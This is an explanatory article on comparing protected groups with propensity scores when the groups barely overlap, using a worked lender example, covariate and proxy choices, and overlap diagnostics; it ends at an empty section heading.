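# Propensity-score fairness comparisons when protected groups barely overlap

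## What a propensity score does in a fairness analysis

A fairness analysis compares how a decision procedure, such as a bank's rule for granting loans, treats people from different groups. The simplest version subtracts the rate of favorable decisions in one group from the rate in the other. This gap is hard to interpret because the groups usually differ in other ways that affect the decision. If one group has lower incomes, a lender that looks only at income will approve fewer of its members. Analysts therefore try to account for such differences, often with a propensity score, which is the probability that a person belongs to the protected group given their other characteristics. They then compare people from different groups who have similar scores.

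The method works only if similar people exist in both groups, and in some data they mostly do not. Income, neighborhood and work history together can predict a person's group almost perfectly. The estimated probabilities of group membership then cluster near 0 and 1, with few people in between. The usual software can still produce an estimate from such data, but judging how much that estimate is worth requires first knowing what the score does when the groups overlap.

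### From the auditor's question to a calculation

An auditor wants to know whether people who differ only in group receive different treatment. To measure this, the auditor needs a group variable, a set of covariates and an outcome. Group 1 is the protected group and group 0 is the comparison group. The covariates are the characteristics, other than group membership, that the comparison holds equal. *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis* (Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a bank's loan records, where the groups are women and men, the covariates include occupation, income, age and debts, and the outcome is whether the bank grants the loan. The outcome can also be a measure of how well a predictive model works for each group, as in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025).

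Take an invented lender with 2,000 applicants in group 1 and 8,000 in group 0. The only covariate is income, in three bands.

| Income band | Group 1 applicants | Group 1 approved | Group 0 applicants | Group 0 approved | Propensity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,800 | 30% | 80 | 40% | 0.957 |
| Middle | 180 | 60% | 720 | 65% | 0.20 |
| High | 20 | 90% | 7,200 | 92% | 0.003 |
| All | 2,000 | 33.3% | 8,000 | 89.1% | |

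The lender approves 666 of the 2,000 applicants in group 1 and 7,124 of the 8,000 in group 0, so the raw gap is 55.8 percentage points. But within the bands, group 1 trails by only 10, 5 and 2 points. Most of the raw gap must arise because nine in ten group 1 applicants are in the low band and nine in ten group 0 applicants are in the high one.

The last column holds the propensity scores. Writing Z for group and X for covariates, the score is

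e(x) = Pr(Z = 1 | X = x),

and with one covariate in three bands it is a matter of counting. The low band has 1,880 applicants, of whom 1,800 belong to group 1, so its score is 1,800/1,880, or 0.957. The middle band gives 180/900 and the high band 20/7,220. Everyone in a band has the same score, whichever group they belong to.

### Why one number can stand in for many covariates

With three bands, the auditor can compare applicants within each band and doesn't need a propensity score. The score becomes useful when there are twenty covariates and almost no two applicants match on all of them. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) introduced it in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* for medical and social research, where "group" meant treated or untreated. They proved that among people with the same propensity score, the covariates have the same distribution in both groups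 (X is independent of Z given e(X)).

The lender's middle band illustrates why this holds. Suppose its 900 applicants include 300 who are self-employed and 600 on a salary, and that in both sets one applicant in five belongs to group 1. Then group 1 contributes 60 self-employed and 120 salaried applicants, and group 0 contributes 240 and 480. Each group is one-third self-employed. Comparing the two groups at a score of 0.20 therefore balances employment type without sorting anyone by it. The same reasoning works for any number of profiles that share a score. Rosenbaum and Rubin also showed that the propensity score is the coarsest summary with this property, so any function of the covariates that lumps together people with different scores loses the balance.

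The result has limits in fairness work. It concerns averages, so two people with equal scores may be very different; one might have a high income and large debts, and the other a low income and small debts. It covers only the covariates used in the score, so differences in other variables remain. It also holds for the true score, which an analyst normally has to estimate. Counting works for the lender's three bands, but Rosenbaum and Rubin noted that once the covariates take more than a few values, the observed proportion at most profiles is exactly 0 or 1, often because the profile contains a single person. Analysts therefore fit a model, most often a logistic regression, which pools information across profiles to estimate scores between 0 and 1.

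### Overlap

Overlap, or positivity, is the condition that people with any given covariates can turn up in both groups. Formally,

0 < e(x) < 1 for every x that occurs in the population.

The inequality means that no kind of applicant belongs to one group with certainty. Some statisticians, including Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) in *Positivity*, also require the probability of each group to stay above some small fixed number, because a probability of one in a billion satisfies the inequality but is too small to be useful.

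Overlap can fail in two ways. A structural violation occurs when overlap fails in the population itself, so more data of the same kind cannot fix it. A practical violation occurs when overlap holds in the population, but the sample has few or no people from one group at some covariate values. Terminology varies. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025), for example, uses "deterministic" and "theoretical" for structural violations and "stochastic" for practical ones.

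If the 80 group 0 applicants are removed from the lender's low band, the score there becomes exactly 1. If the lender takes low-income applications only through a scheme that admits nobody from group 0, the violation is structural. If a few such people apply in most years but none did in this one, it is practical. The table is the same in both cases. Zivich and colleagues make the same point with a small dataset in which one of four covariate profiles contains 15 people who took some action and nobody who did not. They imagine that the data came either from a population where people with that profile can never go without the action, or from one where they do so with probability 0.01. In the second population, about 86% of samples of 15 people with that profile would contain nobody who went without the action, so an empty cell in a sample of that size is very weak evidence of a structural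 violation.

Practical and structural violations differ in whether a quantity is identified, meaning that unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would fix its value. Under a practical violation, the approval rate of low-income group 0 applicants is identified, but the auditor lacks the data to estimate it well. Under a structural violation, there are no such applicants, and no number of loan files could determine what their approval rate would be without a further assumption. Zivich and colleagues therefore treat structural violations as a problem of identifiability and practical ones as a problem of estimation. Karim (2026), in *Three routes to one answer*, notes that where one group is absent, any number the analyst reports is an extrapolation from a model of the outcome, however sophisticated the estimator.

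The original lender does satisfy overlap in every band, though only just. Its scores look very different from those in *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026), a study of minority and nonminority drivers on online platforms. Minority drivers make up about 14% of that sample, and their most common score is near 0.20, against about 0.10 for nonminority drivers. The two distributions cover much the same range, and a driver's score gives little away about the driver's group. (The study did first drop everyone with a score outside 0.05 to 0.95, a rule that would remove both the low and the high band at the lender.)

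### Holding income equal

To hold income equal, the auditor can ask how group 0 would have fared with group 1's incomes. Group 1 is 90% low band, 9% middle and 1% high. Applying those shares to group 0's approval rates gives

0.90 × 40% + 0.09 × 65% + 0.01 × 92% = 42.8%.

Group 1's actual rate is 33.3%, which leaves a gap of 9.5 points. The other 46.3 points of the raw gap come from the difference in incomes between the groups. *Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same decomposition on a different outcome, the number of candidate labels a classifier returns for each person. As the paper points out, the part due to composition can be large enough to reverse the sign of the comparison. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a group does worse overall but better in some or all of the strata.

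This does not happen at the lender, where group 1 does worse in every band. But the 9.5-point gap depends heavily on the 80 people from group 0 in the low band, which supplies 36 of the 42.8 points in the reweighted rate. The lender approved 32 of those 80 people. Had it approved 24, the gap would have been about half a point.

With many covariates, the analyst cannot compare the groups band by band and uses the propensity score instead. Matching is the more intuitive approach. For each person in group 1, the analyst looks for a counterpart in group 0 with the same or nearly the same covariates, then compares outcomes across the pairs. Counterpart fairness, a criterion for predictive models, relies on such pairs. In practice, the analyst usually searches for the nearest propensity score. At the lender, if each group 0 applicant can be used only once, matching yields 80 pairs in the low-income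 band, 180 in the middle and 20 in the high. The expected gap over these pairs is 6.2 points. The other 1,720 members of group 1, all with low incomes, are excluded. Li and Li (2022) observe in *Using propensity scores for racial disparities analysis* that matching in effect secures overlap by discarding people who have no match, and that the matching algorithm defines only implicitly whom the result describes. If group 0 applicants can be reused, all 2,000 members of group 1 are matched and the gap returns to 9.5 points, but each low-income group 0 applicant then stands in for more than twenty people.

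Weighting keeps everyone and changes how much each person counts. To give group 0 the same income distribution as group 1, the analyst leaves group 1 unweighted and weights each group 0 applicant by e(x)/(1 − e(x)), the odds of belonging to group 1. This weight is 1,800/80, or 22.5, in the low band, 0.25 in the middle band, and about 0.003 in the high band. The 80, 720 and 7,200 applicants of group 0 then count as 1,800, 180 and 20, exactly as in group 1, and their weighted approval rate is the same 42.8% as before. Qureshi and colleagues use this weight to compare denial rates among similar applicants. An advantage of weighting is that the analyst must choose in advance whom the result should describe. Unlike matching, however, it has no step that makes a missing counterpart obvious, and a weight as large as 22.5 is easy to overlook in a spreadsheet.

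### Whom the gap describes

The target population of an estimated gap is the group of people it describes. The lender's gap is 10 points at low incomes and 2 points at high incomes, so the average gap depends heavily on the mix of incomes in the target population.

| Target population | Low band | Middle band | High band | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 18.8% | 9.0% | 72.2% | 3.8 points |
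| Group 1 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 9.5 points |
| Group 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% | 2.4 points |
| People who could be in either group | 31.8% | 59.9% | 8.3% | 6.3 points |

All four figures come from the same applications and approval rates, but they measure different things, so none of them is the single correct figure. The average over group 1 describes the shortfall that the lender's protected applicants face, and is the natural choice if the complaint comes from them. The average over everyone describes the whole applicant pool, in which most people have high incomes. For the last row, the analyst weights each band in proportion to e(x)(1 − e(x)), which is largest at a score of 0.5 and shrinks toward zero at either end. These are called overlap weights, and the population they produce at the lender consists mainly of middle-income applicants.

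Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, combine these choices in one formula. The analyst picks a function h(x) that sets how much each covariate profile counts, relative to its share of the population. Members of group 1 get the weight h(x)/e(x) and members of group 0 get h(x)/(1 − e(x)). Setting h to 1 gives the average over everyone, and setting it to e(x) gives the average over group 1. Setting h to 1 also risks very large weights. For example, a group 1 applicant in the high band gets a weight of 361, because 20 people have to represent 7,220. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky object to automatically choosing the whole population or one group, partly because a set of records often does not represent any natural population.

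The choice of population can change the result a lot, and it can be hard to tell why. Li and Li compared health spending among 9,830 White and 1,446 Asian adults in a 2009 US survey, holding health status, age, gender and marital status equal. Before any adjustment, the White adults spent $2,764 more on average. After adjustment, the difference was $2,167 averaged over everyone, $2,310 over the White group, and $1,227 over people who could be in either group. Many of the propensity scores were close to 1, and the weights for the first two populations left some covariates badly out of balance, with standard errors about five times as large as for the third. Li and Li think those two estimates are probably biased. The third estimate may be lower partly because the disparity is smaller among people with similar health, and partly because the first two estimates failed to hold health equal.

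### Causal and descriptive claims

At group 1's incomes, the lender's average approval rate is 9.5 points higher for group 0, but this alone doesn't show that group membership caused the difference. A causal claim compares what happens to people with what would have happened to them otherwise, and for a characteristic like race, it isn't obvious what "otherwise" means. Many statisticians hold that something can be a cause only if it could be changed, at least hypothetically. Studies of discrimination often get around this by focusing on the decision-maker. Leavitt (2026) explains in *Which Effect of Race?* that these studies define the effect as the difference between a decision-maker's responses to two differently racialized individuals. At the lender, this would be the difference between a loan officer's responses to a group 1 file and a group 0 file.

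An auditor who wants to read such an effect off past decisions needs several assumptions. Labrecque (2026), in *How do causal assumptions work?*, lists four for studies that adjust for covariates:

- consistency, meaning that the outcome on record is the one that would have followed had someone set the person's condition deliberately
- exchangeability, meaning that once the covariates are equal, nothing else that affects the outcome differs between the groups
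- positivity
- no measurement error

Exchangeability is usually the hardest assumption to believe. If the loan officers also looked at credit histories and the auditor has only incomes, then credit history may account for some or all of the 9.5 points. Qureshi and colleagues call their reweighted gap causal, but concede that a gap may reflect covariates the analysis left out. The fairness measures of Khademi and colleagues, which average a causal effect of group membership, also need assumptions of this kind.

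Li and Li argue that for much work on disparities the analyst need not make the causal claim at all. They define a controlled descriptive comparison, which is a gap between groups with covariates held equal and no claim that group membership caused it. For each covariate profile x the quantity of interest is

τ(x) = E(Y | Z = 1, X = x) − E(Y | Z = 0, X = x),

where Y is the outcome, and the analyst averages τ(x) over a target population. Both terms are averages of outcomes that actually occurred. No hypothetical outcomes come into it, so the analyst does not have to assume that the covariates include everything relevant, or that one applicant's result is independent of another's. The missing credit histories do not make the 9.5 points false as a description of applicants with equal incomes. Nor would a fixed lending budget, under which one approval may cost someone else a loan. The balancing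 result survives as well, since it concerns only groups and covariates and does not mention causes. The price is that the auditor may not call the gap discrimination on this evidence alone.

Overlap is the only assumption Li and Li keep for both descriptive and causal comparisons. For descriptive work, their reason is operational: scores near 0 or 1 make estimates highly variable. They reserve the conceptual reason for causal work, where one cannot conceive of a person's outcome in the other group if that person could not possibly have belonged to it. This seems to understate the need for overlap in descriptive work, because their own definition of τ(x) subtracts group 0's average outcome at x, which does not exist where group 0 has no members at x. In the variant of the lender with no low-income applicants from group 0, τ(x) is therefore undefined in the low band, even as a description,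 and that band holds 90% of group 1.

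## Choosing which characteristics to hold equal

In the variant of the lender example, group 1's low-income applicants lack counterparts only because the auditor chose to hold income equal. If the auditor held nothing equal, every applicant would have the same propensity score, about 0.20, and the groups would overlap perfectly, but the comparison would then give only the raw gap. The choice of covariates determines both whether the groups overlap and what the gap between them means.

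Adding a covariate tends to move the scores further apart. In the original lender's middle band, every score is 0.20 and group 1 trails by 5 points. Suppose the band's 900 applicants live in two districts.

| District | Group 1 applicants | Group 1 approved | Group 0 applicants | Group 0 approved | Propensity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 160 | 94 (58.75%) | 320 | 188 (58.75%) | 0.33 |
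| West | 20 | 14 (70%) | 400 | 280 (70%) | 0.05 |
| Both | 180 | 108 (60%) | 720 | 468 (65%) | 0.20 |

The old score of 0.20 is the average of the two new ones, weighted by the number of applicants in each district. In general, if W is the added covariate,

e(x) = E[e(X, W) | X = x].

Dropping a covariate averages the propensity scores over its values, and that average can lie well between 0 and 1 even when every individual score is exactly 0 or 1. So dropping a covariate can restore overlap and adding one can destroy it, but never the reverse. Qureshi and colleagues warn against using too many covariates or adding powers and products of covariates to the model, since either can push estimated scores to exactly 0 or 1.

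Holding district equal also makes the 5-point gap disappear, because the lender approves both groups at the same rate within each district. Group 1 does worse overall only because most of its members live in the East. The auditor may be right to hold district equal if people in the East really do miss more payments. But if the lender marked the East down because group 1 lives there, holding district equal hides the practice the auditor is looking for. The applications and approvals in the table would be the same in both cases, so somebody has to judge whether district is an acceptable reason to refuse a loan, which can't be determined from the scores.

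### Proxies

A proxy is a covariate that largely reveals group membership. A standard example comes from the Adult dataset, 48,842 US census records that researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its "relationship" column gives the person's position in the household, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository lists "husband" and "wife" among the column's six values. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, counts 19,716 husbands, of whom 100.0% are men after rounding, and 2,331 wives, of whom 99.9% are women. Sharma's statistical bounds on these shares imply that one husband is a woman and three wives are men.

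Husbands and wives make up 45% of the dataset. If the propensity score is the probability of being a woman given relationship alone, it is about 0.00005 for a husband and 0.999 for a wife. In an average over everyone, the one woman recorded as a husband would get a weight of 19,716. In an average over women, each of the three men recorded as wives would represent 776 women. The result could therefore depend on a few typing errors in the original records.

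Discarding the relationship column loses little information, because "husband" combines two facts, being married and being male, and the dataset records marital status separately. Of the 22,379 people listed as married to a civilian spouse, 88.9% are men, which leaves nearly 2,500 women, enough for a comparison. Qureshi and colleagues drop relationship from their propensity score and keep marital status.

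The German credit data, another standard test set, are harder to repair. *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 1994) covers 1,000 loans and combines "personal status and sex" in a single attribute. Its five codes are divorced or separated men; divorced, separated or married women; single men; married or widowed men; and single women. If an analyst derives sex from this attribute and also holds the attribute equal, every applicant will get a propensity score of exactly 0 or 1, because each code identifies the applicant's sex.

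The codes were also wrong. According to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data, single men share a code with women who are not single, so nobody can recover sex from the attribute. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that many fairness studies have continued to extract it. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022), for instance, compares default rates for 310 women (35.2%) and 690 men (27.7%), but some of the applicants counted as women may be single men. Dropping the attribute from the covariates would restore overlap in such a study, but the study would still compare two mislabeled groups.

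### Testing a rule for removing proxies

To choose covariates, Qureshi and colleagues first look for columns strongly associated with both group membership and the decision. They then remove proxies for the group, using a cutoff such as a correlation above 95%, and leave the final selection to an expert in the field.

A correlation cutoff is a poor way to detect lost overlap, because correlation averages over the whole dataset, whereas overlap can fail at a single value of a covariate. In Sharma's figures, the correlation between being a husband and being male is only 0.58, and between being a wife and being female 0.32. These correlations are low because about 40% of the men in the data are not husbands, so someone who isn't a husband could be either sex. Qureshi and colleagues give no figure for relationship, so it is unclear whether they removed it because of their cutoff or by judgement.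 The variant of the lender example would also pass the test, since the correlation between having a low income and belonging to group 1 is 0.94, just under the cutoff, although 90% of group 1 has no counterpart.

Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, proposes looking instead at the value or range of a covariate where the group is most concentrated. The covariate counts as a proxy if the group's share there reaches a threshold

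T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of the whole population and B is the factor by which the covariate must multiply the odds of belonging to the group. This share is the propensity score that the covariate would produce on its own, so the test bears directly on overlap. It also picks up what correlation misses. In one simulation, a group that made up 20% of the population accounted for about 96% of people in one narrow range of a covariate, and the correlation was still only 0.02.

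With B set to 19, the value Sharma uses for illustration, the threshold for the lender's group 1 is 0.826. The low band's score of 0.957 exceeds that, so income is a proxy. If the auditor removes income, every applicant's score becomes 0.20 and overlap is complete, but the gap goes from 9.5 points back to 55.8. The lender's behavior hasn't changed; the auditor is now comparing all applicants instead of applicants with equal incomes. If ability to repay is a legitimate ground for lending, an auditor who presents the 55.8 points as unequal treatment is blaming the lender for a difference in incomes.

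Sharma accepts that some covariates carry evidence of group membership and still belong in a model. Credit scores, for example, differ between demographic groups, yet practitioners do not treat their use as unequal treatment in itself. Sharma discusses a narrower definition of a proxy, attributed to the US Federal Reserve, under which a covariate is a proxy only if its power to predict the outcome comes entirely from its association with the group. Income would not be a proxy if it predicted repayment among members of the same group, however well it separated the groups. This definition is more relevant to whether using a covariate is justified, but it doesn't settle the question. The law or the public might reject the use of district even if it predicted repayment within both groups.

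Removing proxies one at a time can also fail because covariates that reveal little separately can reveal the group together. For example, the shared code in the German data leaves sex uncertain on its own. If the bank's files also had a separate column for marital status, the two together would identify the single people with that code as men and the others as women. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) set out legal tests for proxies in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, but caution that a model can fall outside those tests and still discriminate directly.

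An analyst could compromise by making the covariate less detailed. Sharma gives the example of capping the recorded length of an applicant's credit history so that it no longer reveals age but still helps to predict repayment. That may work well in a lending model, but in an audit it amounts to partly dropping the covariate. Suppose the auditor of the variant merges the low and middle income bands. The merged band has 1,980 applicants from group 1 and 720 from group 0, so overlap holds. Its approval gap is 32.3 points, but to get that figure the auditor has to treat the two groups' incomes as equal, even though all of the band's group 0 applicants have middle incomes and most of its group 1 applicants have low ones.

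### Covariates that come after group membership

Rosenbaum and Rubin designed the propensity score for treatments that begin at a particular time, so the analyst can restrict the covariates to those fixed beforehand. Almost nothing about a person is fixed before their race or sex. Schooling, income, occupation and health all develop later, and a person's group may have influenced each of them (some scholars would count such traits as part of what race is). A covariate that carries some of the group's influence on the outcome is a mediator, and holding it equal removes the part of the disparity that runs through it.

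At the lender, 46.3 points of the raw gap come from the difference in incomes. If employers pay group 1 less for the same work, those points may also result from discrimination, though by employers rather than the lender. A regulator examining the lender's conduct can reasonably hold income equal, but a government that wants to know who can get credit, and why, has good reason to let income differ.

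Working hours raise a similar problem in the Adult data. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) finds about seven times as many men as women among people who work more than 40 hours a week. Longer hours are an obvious reason for higher pay, but they may also reflect who looks after the children. Choi (2024), in *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities*, describes a study of emergency surgery in which adjusting for the hospital, in addition to patient characteristics, substantially reduced the estimated racial disparity. The smaller figure is a fair estimate of the disparity between patients at the same hospital. It leaves out any harm from Black and White patients going to different hospitals, which may be the part a health department could do most to reduce.

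### Health need and socioeconomic status

Health researchers widely use a 2003 definition from the US Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine, to decide which differences to hold equal. It defines a health care disparity as a racial or ethnic difference in the quality of care that is not due to health status, clinical needs or treatment preferences. Analysts usually apply this by adjusting for health but not for socioeconomic factors such as income and education. If Black patients receive less care because they are poorer, that difference counts as part of the disparity. *Health Care Affordability Problems by Income Level and Subsidy Eligibility in Medicare* takes the same approach to comparing income groups, adjusting only for age, sex and health.

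The definition still leaves some discretion. Choi calls this only one way to implement it, and Li and Li point out that researchers have no agreed measure of patients' preferences.

Leaving socioeconomic status out of the propensity score is not enough to satisfy the definition. Poorer people tend to be in worse health, so weighting White patients to match the health of Black patients can make the White patients poorer on average, which removes some of the difference the definition was meant to keep. Cook, McGuire and Meara (2009) found that the ordinary propensity score method did not meet the definition, but that two methods that restore each group's socioeconomic distribution did.

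One of these, "rank and replace", uses a model of the outcome. The analyst estimates how much each person's socioeconomic status contributes to their predicted outcome, and ranks people within each race by that contribution after weighting. The analyst then replaces each person's contribution with the one at the same rank in their race's original distribution. Li and Li applied this to their comparison of White and Asian health spending. Among people who could be in either group, the difference fell from $1,227 to $1,063. Averaged over everyone, it went from $2,167 more for White adults to $933 less, with a standard error of $1,963. Restoring socioeconomic differences did not fix the poor overlap in health that had already made the estimate for everyone unreliable.

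Choi's alternative, "deweighting", uses two propensity scores. The full score e(x) uses health and socioeconomic status, while the second score, e_S(x), uses socioeconomic status alone. To give White patients the health of Black patients with the same socioeconomic status, the analyst leaves Black patients unweighted and gives each White patient the weight

[e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ÷ [e_S(x) / (1 − e_S(x))].

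The first factor equalizes everything, and dividing by the second undoes the part due to socioeconomic status. For example, 200 patients might have the same education and income, with 60 of them Black and 140 White. Forty of the Black patients and 60 of the White patients are severely ill. The socioeconomic score is 0.30 for all 200, and the full score is 0.40 for the severely ill and 0.20 for the rest. Each severely ill White patient therefore gets a weight of 1.56, and each other White patient gets 0.58. The 60 severely ill White patients then count as 93.3 people, and the other 80 count as 46.7. After weighting, two-thirds of the White patients are severely ill, the same share as among the Black patients. The White total is still 140, so this level of education and income remains as common among White patients as before.

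Choi used the method to test whether Black patients in intensive care were less likely than White patients to receive right heart catheterization, in which doctors thread a thin tube into the heart to take measurements. The data covered 5,380 patients, 920 Black and 4,460 White. Doctors at the time thought the procedure helped patients. White patients tended to have lower blood pressure, which could justify using it more often, so Choi adjusted for 27 health variables, including blood pressure. Socioeconomic status consisted of education and income, each split into two categories. The table gives the difference in catheterization rates in percentage points, with negative numbers meaning that Black patients received the procedure less often. Before adjustment, the difference was −1.86.

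| Method | Everyone | Black patients | People who could be in either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score for health and socioeconomic status | −0.16 | +1.51 | +0.98 |
| The same, fitted separately by education and income | −1.33 | +0.64 | +0.27 |
| Score for health only | −0.03 | −0.14 | −0.48 |
| Deweighting | −2.44 | −0.35 | −0.88 |

Choi observes that among Black patients, adjusting for everything reversed the sign of the difference, and calls this over-adjustment. That fits the definition, but the evidence for it is weak because none of the estimates is statistically significant, and the 95% interval for the +1.51 estimate runs from −2.28 to +5.30. There is better evidence that deweighting works as intended. In the original data, 11.6% of Black patients and 25.8% of White patients had incomes of at least $25,000. After deweighting to the health of all patients combined, the figures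 were 12.8% and 28.0%, so the income difference was largely unchanged.

Deweighting can also help when socioeconomic status separates the groups. In an average over everyone, a White patient's weight is (1 − e_S(x)) / (1 − e(x)). If education and income alone push both scores to 0.98, this weight is 1 instead of the ordinary 50. But if health separates the groups among people with the same education and income, the weights are still extreme. Choi also warns that scores fitted within small socioeconomic subgroups can be unstable.

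### Leaving out too much and putting in too much

Omitted-variable bias arises when an analyst leaves out a covariate that is a proper reason for the decision and differs between the groups. The gap then includes differences that the covariate would have justified. Included-variable bias arises when the analyst holds equal a covariate that is not a proper reason, which removes part of the unfairness the study is meant to measure. In the lender's middle band, reporting a gap of 5 points is omitted-variable bias if district is a proper reason for refusing a loan, and reporting zero is included-variable bias if it isn't.

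Leaving out a characteristic can also make a disparity look smaller. Cook and colleagues compared Black and White Americans' access to care and found that using less detailed health information significantly reduced the estimated disparities. We would expect this if Black patients had greater health needs that the less detailed data missed, because equal treatment of people with unequal needs would then look fair.

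The study by Qureshi and colleagues seems to have the opposite problem. They hold marital status equal because it is associated with both sex and income. Their adjusted measure shows married women favored by 1.2 points and other women disadvantaged by 20.2 points. They then remark that marital status intuitively should not affect income. If it shouldn't, it is hard to see why the comparison should treat it as an explanation for income differences between men and women. *A Normative approach to Attest Digital Discrimination* (2020) instead lists marital status and relationship as protected characteristics in the same data, alongside gender and race.

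The number of defensible choices grows quickly with the number of covariates. *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, a tutorial on measuring health inequality, counts eight possible judgements about which sources of inequality are fair when there are three variables, since each can be judged fair or unfair. Twelve covariates would give 4,096 possible judgements.

### An order of work

The safest approach is to choose the fairness question before looking at the propensity scores. For a lender, "Do applicants with equal ability to repay have equal chances of approval?" and "Do the two groups have equal access to credit?" are both reasonable questions, but they require different covariates.

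The auditor then writes down a reason for including or leaving out each candidate covariate. For the question about ability to repay, the notes might look like this.

| Candidate | Reason | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Affects whether the applicant can keep up payments | Hold equal |
| District | May predict repayment, but may also carry past discrimination | Report results with and without it |
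| "Husband" or "wife" | Records sex as well as marriage | Leave out; consider marital status separately |
| Loan officer's own rating | Part of the conduct under examination | Leave out |

The auditor fits the propensity score only after this. Fitting it requires the groups and covariates but not the approvals, so the auditor can finish the design without knowing which choice would make the lender look better. Qureshi and colleagues give up this protection when they select covariates by their association with the decision. Their method can preserve overlap by excluding covariates that have no bearing on the decision, but the auditor can often identify these from the lender's written policies.

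When reasonable people disagree about whether to adjust for a covariate, reporting several analyses is better than reporting one. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Health Care Experiences for Veterans* uses three. The first adjusts for age, sex, health and the type and year of care, the second adds rural location and the local supply of doctors, and the third adds education, insurance and other socioeconomic factors. Readers can see how much of the difference remains at each step and decide which analysis answers their question.

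If the groups' propensity scores then barely overlap, the written reasons for holding each characteristic equal limit which ones the auditor can drop. The auditor can drop a column that only repeats the group label, but has to keep income as long as the question is about applicants with equal ability to repay, even if most of group 1 has no counterparts. An auditor who drops income anyway should say that the question is now about access to credit.

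## Reading the overlap diagnostics

After choosing the covariates and fitting the propensity score, the auditor needs to find out how many people have counterparts and who the rest are. Several diagnostics help with this, and none uses the outcomes. It makes sense to start with a plot, then summarize how far apart the groups are, work out how much information the separation leaves, and finally look for the kinds of people who lack counterparts. An auditor who stops early can be misled, because each diagnostic misses something that another picks up.

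### Plotting the scores

The usual first plot is a mirrored histogram, with group 1's propensity scores above a horizontal line and group 0's below it. Each group's bars should add up to 100%, because with raw counts the larger group's bars would dwarf the smaller group's. A tall bar opposite a short or missing one means many people in one group have few counterparts in the other. At the lender, 90% of group 1 and 1% of group 0 have a score of 0.957, 9% of each group have a score of 0.20, and 1% of group 1 and 90% of group 0 have a score of 0.003.

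The probability scale squashes the scores that matter most. Scores of 0.99 and 0.9999 fall in the same bar, but when the analyst weights group 0 to resemble group 1, a person with the first score counts as 99 people and a person with the second as 9,999. A second histogram should therefore use the log-odds,

log[e(x) / (1 − e(x))],

which puts those two scores at 4.6 and 9.2. The lender's bands land at 3.1, −1.4 and −5.9. *ProximalFM* (2026) has a good example of what the ordinary scale conceals. Its simulated datasets hold every score between 0.001 and 0.999, and only a logarithmic axis makes the pile of scores at those limits visible.

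The target population determines which end of the plot matters. An average over group 1 requires only that scores stay away from 1, as D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) note in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, and an average over group 0 requires only that they stay away from 0. The very low score in the lender's high band does not harm an average over group 1, because the band's 20 group 1 applicants can be compared with 7,200 group 0 applicants.

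### The base-rate trap

Suppose group 1 makes up 2% of a sample and has the same covariate distribution as group 0. Overlap is perfect, and each member of group 1 has 49 counterparts in group 0. Because the covariates don't help predict anyone's group, every score is 0.02. The histogram has a single bar near the left edge, and a rule that discards scores below 0.05 would discard everyone. Classification accuracy is also misleading here, because guessing "group 0" every time is right for 98% of people.

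To avoid the trap, the analyst can compare the odds at a given score with the odds in the whole sample. If π is group 1's share of the sample, Bayes' rule gives

[e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ÷ [π / (1 − π)] = f₁(x) / f₀(x),

where f₁(x) and f₀(x) are the shares of group 1 and group 0 with covariates x. A ratio of 1 means that the profile is equally common in both groups. At the lender, the odds in the whole sample are 0.25, and the ratios for the three bands are 90, 1 and 1/90. The middle band's score of 0.20 looks low, but it is exactly what the auditor would see if income had nothing to do with group. The same correction puts the low scores in *Fighting discrimination with reputation* in perspective: the most common scores among minority and nonminority drivers correspond to ratios of about 1.5 and 0.7.

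### Measuring the distance between the groups

The standardized difference divides the gap between two group means by a typical standard deviation:

|mean₁ − mean₀| / √[(s₁² + s₀²) / 2],

where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations within each group. *Generative Flows for Potential Outcomes and Counterfactuals* (2025) applies this formula to individual covariates, and it works for the score too. The lender's mean score is 0.880 in group 1 and 0.030 in group 0, which makes the standardized difference 4.7. On the log-odds scale it is 5.2.

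Applying the formula only to individual covariates can miss a lack of overlap. If everyone in group 1 had a middle income and group 0 were half poor and half rich, the average incomes could be equal although nobody had a counterpart. The true propensity score avoids this problem because it is high wherever group 1 is concentrated. But the standardized difference ignores the shape of the distributions. Two normal distributions 4.7 standard deviations apart would share only 2% of their area, whereas the lender's groups share 11%, by a measure described below. Most of each group sits in one tight cluster, which keeps the standard deviations small and exaggerates the distance.

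The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, avoids this problem by using only the order of the scores. If the analyst draws one person at random from each group, the AUC is the probability that the person from group 1 has the higher score, with ties counting as half:

AUC = Pr(S₁ > S₀) + ½ Pr(S₁ = S₀).

At the lender, the group 1 applicant has a low income and the group 0 applicant has a higher one in 0.90 × 0.99 = 89.1% of draws. In another 0.09 × 0.90 = 8.1%, the group 1 applicant is in the middle band and the group 0 applicant is in the high band. They tie in 2.6% of draws. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.891 + 0.081 + 0.013 = 0.985.

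An AUC of 0.5 means that the score separates the groups no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that everyone in group 1 has a higher score than everyone in group 0. The analyst should calculate it on people whose records were not used to fit the model, since a flexible model can appear to separate the groups by memorizing those records. *Doubly Robust Functional Representation Learning for Longitudinal Causal Inference with Irregular Histories* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.720 for a study of surgical patients in which all scores were between 0.05 and 0.95. *Generative Flows* reports 0.948 for the IBM benchmark dataset, where 37% of the scores were below 0.01 or above 0.99, and at least one covariate still differed between the groups by more than a standard deviation after weighting.

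### The shared part of the two distributions

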